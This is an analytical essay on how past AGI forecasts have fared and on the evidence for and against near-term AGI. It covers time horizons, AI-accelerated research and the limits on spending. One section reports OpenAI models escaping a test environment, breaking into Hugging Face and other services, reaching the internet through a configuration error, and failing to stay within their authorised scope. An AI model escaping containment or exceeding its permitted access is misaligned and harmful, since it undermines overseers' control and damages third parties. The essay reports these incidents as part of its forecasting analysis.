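The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts at first took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, explained that the group had overestimated the starting point. For example, if the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2 times to 1.5, and it really rose from 1.0 to 1.25, the increase would be 0.25, or 83% of the predicted 0.3. But measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, progress would be only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted increase.

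This speed-up is the most important quantity in the scenario and the one graders know least about, because nobody can observe it directly. The research organisation METR ran a controlled trial with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that they took longer when they could use AI, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed.

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. Revenue had grown very fast since the previous grading, but the grades are not fully comparable because the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench. The group also admitted that the survey it had chosen to measure public concern about AI showed no progress, and that China had not merged its AI companies' projects as the scenario described.

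The group calculates that if progress continues at 75% of the predicted pace, companies will have an automated coder in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than give it up. The scenario's dramatic acceleration comes after the period graded so far, so the forecast could be right about the slow years and still be wrong about the acceleration.

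Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and 2027 was his most likely year. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update whose title says the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all.

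Since August the group has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast is now conditional, like the American fusion plan of 1976, so a late arrival will no longer count against it if governments or companies slow the work down.

### What company leaders said

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata, who collects such predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked this one false. Some readers were less sure, because Amodei did not say whose code he meant. A script can produce millions of worthless lines, so AI's share of all the lines in the world means little. One reader took him to mean economically useful code, and another linked to an assessment that the claim was false even at Anthropic. He was probably wrong on any sensible reading, but mainly about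 the timing, because AI has since taken over much more programming.

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata judged this prediction mostly false. During 2025, Musk said that a superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Anthropic forecast that systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, so that forecast will soon be due.

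Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata scored, from executives, researchers and anonymous commentators, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were more or less false. Eight of the nine overestimated AI. The correct one came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made about AI's abilities. Jessicata warns that people who make striking claims about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot to happen in it. The list is evidence that bold public claims did badly, but much weaker evidence of what company leaders believe in private.

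Leaders of AI companies, like sponsors of weapons programmes, have a motive to name early dates because they need investors and staff. But they could name the same dates out of honest optimism.

### Dates from the amount of computation

In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate a date for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs, and another was the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. She weighted the anchors, then estimated how quickly developers' effective computation would grow, meaning the amount they can afford multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it. As with a falling price, the wait in years is the number of tenfold increases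 still needed divided by the number achieved each year.

Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why that now looks late. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but she expected better methods to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, when in fact efficiency tripled each year. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

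Alexander describes the distance to cover as about twelve tenfold steps. A simple calculation from 2020 shows how much each error matters:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 30% a year | 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| Efficiency grows 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 years | 2038 |
| Efficiency triples every year | 8.3-fold | 13 years | 2033 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

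Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because she also expected growth to slow in later decades. Correcting efficiency alone removes nine of the ten years between the first row and the last.

The 68% comes from the only suitable study Cotra had. It measured how much less computation researchers needed in 2019 to match an image-recognition program from 2012, and found that the amount had halved every 16 months. Cotra reduced this rate because she thought progress would be slower on a harder goal. In fact, methods improved faster at the frontier, where researchers had not yet used up the easy ideas. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

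In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure, rather than the bad input, was the real cause. The reader suggested that this pressure had already determined what date would sound reasonable, so Cotra would have responded to a better estimate of efficiency by adjusting something else. She had room to do so, since in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 by changing several other assumptions. Alexander replied that she had little choice about efficiency because she had only one study to use. The table partly supports him, because even that study's unreduced figure gives a date well after the early 2030s.

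So far, though, only an input to Cotra's forecast has proved wrong. The year 2050 has not come, and neither has 2030, the date a recalculation with recent data gives. Alexander calls Cotra's date implausible mainly because informed people now expect AGI sooner, so he is comparing one forecast with another. If AGI arrives by 2030, that will be evidence against her probabilities as well as her median, since she gave it only about an 8% chance.

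### Later dates despite higher scores

On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved later during a period when models were beating forecasts on several benchmarks. In December 2024, its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. By February 2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, those dates had become 2029 and 2033. Over a longer period, the median date has moved earlier, from 2040 in October 2022 to October 2032 in Metaculus's question list for July 2026.

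Part of the move after 2024 can be explained without bad news about AI. Every year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates, so the median of the remaining dates is later. Suppose a forecaster in December 2024 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2025 to 2027, spread evenly over those years, and a 5% chance of arriving in each year after 2031. If 2025 then passes without AGI, and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves about ten months later, to late 2032, which accounts for nearly half of the two-year change.

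Forecasts of AGI also depend on how it is defined. Metaculus's main question requires one system to do several things, including passing a long Turing test and assembling a complicated model car from written instructions, so AGI arrives only when the system has met the last requirement. If forecasters expect the mathematics in 2027, the conversation in 2029 and the car in 2033, they can move the first two dates a year earlier and still expect AGI in 2033. Rapid progress in mathematics may even make assembling the car seem more like the real obstacle.

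Some forecasters also doubt that benchmarks measure how well AI can do real work, because much of that work lacks a test's clear instructions and quick way to check the answer. A forecaster with this view can predict next year's scores accurately and still expect AGI to take decades.

### Scoring AGI itself

In recent forecasts, surveys of researchers and panels of experts have mostly expected progress on mathematics and programming tests later than it came. Some executives and scenario writers have expected change too early, especially in the way people work. Both errors can occur because a company can train a model to do well on a test within months, while a change in working life also depends on cost, reliability and customers. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

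No forecast of AGI has come true yet. Those whose dates have passed were wrong, from Simon's forecast of AGI by 1985 to a programmer's claim, recorded on jessicata's list, that his company would have it by the end of 2025.

Some people think AGI may already have arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that its new model Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr (2026) published in Greek. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 103 AI researchers the following month, 22% said AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. If those 22% are right, most of the medians in this section were too late, but the other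 researchers disagreed with them under the same definition.

Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, a correct forecast of the date would be weak evidence of skill. The predictions that jessicata collected in 2025 alone include dates for AGI or something like it in every year from 2026 to 2031. If it arrives in any of those years, someone will have named the right one, possibly by luck.

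## Whether advanced AI has an engineering path, and what the money adds

Judging the AGI forecasts that are still open requires looking at the engineering path and the economic motive as they stood in late 2026. Company budgets clearly show the motive. Whether a path exists is disputed, and much of the disagreement is about whether a set of steady trends counts as one.

### The case for a path

People who think advanced AI has an engineering path claim that a known procedure for improving models keeps working. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeeded. Doing more of both has so far produced better models, though these people seldom claim that anyone has listed the inventions still needed.

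*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main measurements. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, on top of the yearly tripling in efficiency that Cotra did not foresee. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training computation, and this relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many such increases.

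METR's time horizons have grown even more strikingly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first found that the horizon doubled every seven months, but more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months or less.

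In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. According to Fortune (2026), the later system would be able to set its own research questions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So the first forecast came true on time, but OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the results. By its own data, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

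The trends provide only part of an engineering path. Developers always know the next step, a larger training run with better methods, but nobody knows how many such steps it would take to reach AGI or whether they lead there.

### How much a time horizon reveals

METR tests models on tasks that are mostly in software. It fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and usually defines the model's horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

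Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the first figure would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one, and a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

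The measurements are also imprecise, because few of METR's tasks are hard enough to test the best models. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks METR used. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes are penalized in few of them. He also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own network. If those people were slow, every time horizon METR estimated is too long. But the doubling time would still be right if they were slow by the same factor on short and long tasks.

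Records of real work give much shorter time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

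A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so if horizons on real tasks doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which would mean the delay is getting longer. However, researchers choose which tasks to give the models, and they may choose harder tasks of the same length as the models improve. That would hold down the success rate even though the models were getting better.

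### The case that steps are missing

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks a system must learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is a poor source for this. If he is right, the models' rising scores are not a path to AGI, just as better steam engines were not a path to a working aeroplane for Hiram Maxim.

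In 2022 LeCun gave the example that even a vastly more powerful model trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about what happens to the object. His general claim may still be true, but the episode shows how hard it is to predict what a model cannot learn from text.

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems, and that software tasks are a poor guide to general intelligence. He suspects that much of the recent progress came from adding conventional tools, such as programs that run and check code. The source of the improvement matters to a forecast only if the tools help just with tasks whose answers a program can check.

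Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away. He thinks the remaining problems can be solved and disputes only how long that will take, though he is sometimes listed among the sceptics. His experience with cars taught him that going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. A demonstration that succeeds nine times in ten may therefore come early in the work.

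### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give the most explicit list of steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, though they expected most of the steps to fail. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Their forecast required AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that was already deployed at scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

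| Step | Probability | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | Fast progress on tests, but most researchers deny that AGI exists |
| Make AI learn faster than people | 40% | RL works best where answers are easy to check |
| Cut the cost below $25 an hour | 16% | Agents are cheaper than people for some small research gains |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Driverless taxis run in chosen areas |
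| Expand chips and power | 46% | Very rapid growth, with shortages |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | Local opposition has stopped some data centres |
| Avoid delay caused by AI | 90% | Agents' break-ins led OpenAI to pause training |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | Too early to judge |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | Too early to judge |
| Avoid derailment by depressions | 95% | Too early to judge |

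Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They admit that almost any ten probabilities will multiply to a low number. Ten steps with a 79% chance each give about 10%, and reaching 50% requires about 93% at each step.

Gwern's argument about goals that can be reached by many routes seems to weaken this calculation, because a failed step matters less if people can take another route. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general. Any working algorithm satisfies the first step, and their only firm claim about the technology is that it will run on transistors.

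That answer is good for the first step but weaker for the next two. AI might not have to learn faster than people, since a company can train one system slowly and copy what it learned to a million others. The cost estimate starts from a human brain performing 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gives an 80% chance that AGI needs an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. If a current model uses a trillion operations for each fragment of a word and writes 100 fragments a second, it needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ at the bottom of that range. Such models already complete some programming tasks that take people hours, so at least some human work needs far less computation than the estimate's range, though the work they cannot do may need far more.

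The list could also mislead if the steps share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 90% chance of success at each of five technical steps, or a hard one, with a 10% chance at each. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success at the first is strong evidence that the problem is easy. Conditional probabilities avoid this mistake only if they rise enough after each success, from 50% to 82% and then 89% in this example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made such adjustments.

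Raising the probability of the learning step from 40% to 80% and of the cost step from 16% to 50% brings the total to only 2.5%. Even if every technical step were certain, the five possible derailments would reduce the total to 38%. Most people who give much higher probabilities must therefore reject either the strict definition or the assumption that these derailments would delay AI for so long.

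The definition also affects whether their own past forecasts count as correct. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer forecast that "Level 4" self-driving cars, which need no driver within a limited area, would not be commercial or nearly so by 2021. He counts this forecast as correct, although Waymo was already selling rides in such cars in Phoenix in 2020.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

If AI does some of the research that improves AI, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. In November 2026, METR published a study of this at Anthropic after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

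CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

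Outsiders cannot check the result properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism but said the details could help other companies go faster. METR's index also covers only tasks that are easy to grade. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

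Cunningham and colleagues had asked two months earlier when such a feedback loop would keep accelerating progress without any extra people or computers. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better methods. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (extra research effort from capability) × (extra capability from better methods) > 1

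They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of the methods have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points, and a 9% gain repeated 16 times gives a factor of four. The researchers think the staff probably exaggerated, which would put the true figure below 9%.

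A loop this weak can still speed up research considerably. Suppose a company permanently adds 1% to its research effort, which eventually makes its methods 1% more efficient. On these figures, the better models then add another 0.56%, the next ones about 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. So progress could have nearly doubled, as METR found, even if the loop cannot sustain its own acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It finds that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, which can also begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

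This makes the date of any takeoff very hard to forecast. If each round returned 0.8% instead of 0.56%, the total would be 5%, and at 0.9% it would be 10%, so small errors in the estimate change the total more as the loop approaches the threshold. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

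A loop that crosses the threshold may also fall back below it. Suppose training has two parts that each use one unit of computation, and AI makes one part 100 times more efficient but cannot improve the other. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, and further work on the first part can save almost nothing more. AI may also become excellent at improving software and mathematics, where it can check its answers, while work that requires judgement improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

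### What the spending buys

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Much of this money goes on data centres and chips for AI.

Revenue has also grown quickly. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, both citing unnamed sources. The two figures add up to less than a fifth of the four companies' capital spending, although those companies' data centres also serve many other customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for most of their work with investors' money. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said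 AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The economic motive therefore depends heavily on what investors expect AI to earn later.

Such growth cannot last long. Five more years of 77% growth would bring annual spending to about $12.6 trillion in 2031, roughly 40% of current US GDP. Investors would have to stop well before then unless AI had made the economy much larger.

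Physical supplies may run short sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, their power use still grows 2.4-fold a year, or about 73-fold in five years. Power stations and grid connections take years to build. So do factories for the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and only three companies make this memory in large quantities. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

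When supply cannot expand quickly, more money mainly raises the price. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd sees signs that computation is getting more expensive, though he notes that better algorithms could also cause this by making each chip more valuable. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that AI grew so fast partly because chip factories, digital text and office computers already existed when ChatGPT appeared, which gave developers slack that they can use up only once.

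In the earlier log-uniform example, the range of possible dates for AGI depends on how fast computation for AI grows. If it grows fivefold a year, it passes through a tenfold range of uncertainty in about 1.4 years. At 3.3-fold a year this takes 1.9 years, and at 1.5-fold it takes 5.7. So if growth falls from fivefold to 1.5-fold, the range of dates becomes about four times as wide, even with the same uncertainty about how much computation AGI needs.

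Suppose AGI requires between 1 and 10,000 times the present amount of computation, with equal probability for each tenfold step, and that computation grows fivefold a year for four years, then 1.5-fold a year. AGI then has a 70% chance of arriving in the first four years, at about 17% a year, and a 30% chance of arriving in the following seven, at about 4% a year. The money makes an early date more likely, but if AGI has not arrived after four years, forecasters should expect a longer wait than if fivefold growth had continued. This assumes that computation is the obstacle. If LeCun is right, even 10,000 times the present amount may not produce AGI.

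Toby Ord expects the slowdown to come early, and in a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and computation he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives one reason to expect slower growth in time horizons, which is that RL will soon take up a large share of computation. Increasing RL tenfold raises a developer's total computation by only 9% if RL starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL starts at half.

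METR found no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the study. The finding doesn't rule out a slowdown in computation, which could begin in 2027 and take another year to show in the models.

### When companies stop training

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in the summer of 2026, even though it had enough money and customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned RL run, which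 it restarted on 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays.

After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the computation its researchers used for Astra-class RL fell by 59% in a week, but their use for other models rose enough to offset 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that total use in the RL work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. A pause on one model therefore delays that model more than it delays AI research in general.

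In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* puts this pause at 11 days. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had meanwhile reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

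The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is a small delay for a target set for March 2028. But they took up about a third of the 73 days from 20 July to the end of September. If pauses kept taking up a third of the time from September 2026 onwards, the target would slip to about the end of 2028. This estimate exaggerates the effect, because much other research continued, but a longer series of incidents or a government order could cause a longer delay.

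Safeguards have in effect become a step in the engineering path, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how long they will take. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. But a company's wish to slow down may have little effect on its pace. La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September, while METR was at Anthropic measuring a rate that had nearly doubled.

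### Three targets

The next gains on measured tasks have both an engineering path and a financial motive. Developers have a procedure that has worked for years, and high scores help them attract customers and investors. The threshold is a number on a test. A tenfold increase in METR's time horizon would take 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven, a range of about ten months. Measurement error could add another year or more to that range. The main risk to such a forecast is that the test becomes unreliable before the forecast date, and METR already considers its tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours.

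An automated AI researcher also has strong financial backing, but the engineering path to it is incomplete. OpenAI's agents now write code, run experiments and fix faults, but very little of their output is high-level planning. METR has measured how far agents can get without people on one small problem, training a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were more cost-effective than human researchers only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

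Nobody has agreed on how long a task the automated researcher must complete, or how reliably. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes at 80% success in October 2026, the threshold would be reached in these years:

| Task length required | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| One working week (40 hours) | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |
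| One working month (167 hours) | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |

The range is about eight years, and even the earliest date falls after March 2028. OpenAI could still meet its target if 80% is too strict a standard, or if AI's contribution to research speeds up the doublings. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. But NASA projects that began with immature technology typically ran 55% to 80% over schedule. If OpenAI overran the 29 months between its announcement and its target by as much, it would reach the target between mid-2029 and early 2030.

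AGI, meaning AI that could replace most human labour, has the largest potential financial reward and the least complete engineering path. It needs whatever the automated researcher needs, and probably also the ability to work reliably on ill-defined tasks, a way to learn a job from experience and, for physical jobs, capable robots. Several thresholds are unknown, including how much computation it requires, how reliable employers will insist it be and the price at which they will switch to it. If the forecast is for replacement across the economy, regulators and customers can delay that replacement after the engineering is finished.

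Published forecasts for this target differ by decades. Some company leaders expect it, or something close to it, before 2030. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu predict 2045 or later, even though they run a company that aims to automate all work and would gain from convincing investors that the date is near. They think replacing labour requires changes throughout the economy, much as the Industrial Revolution needed new farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines. Measurements so far are consistent with the whole range from the late 2020s to beyond 2045, and an automated researcher would narrow that range only if research were the bottleneck.
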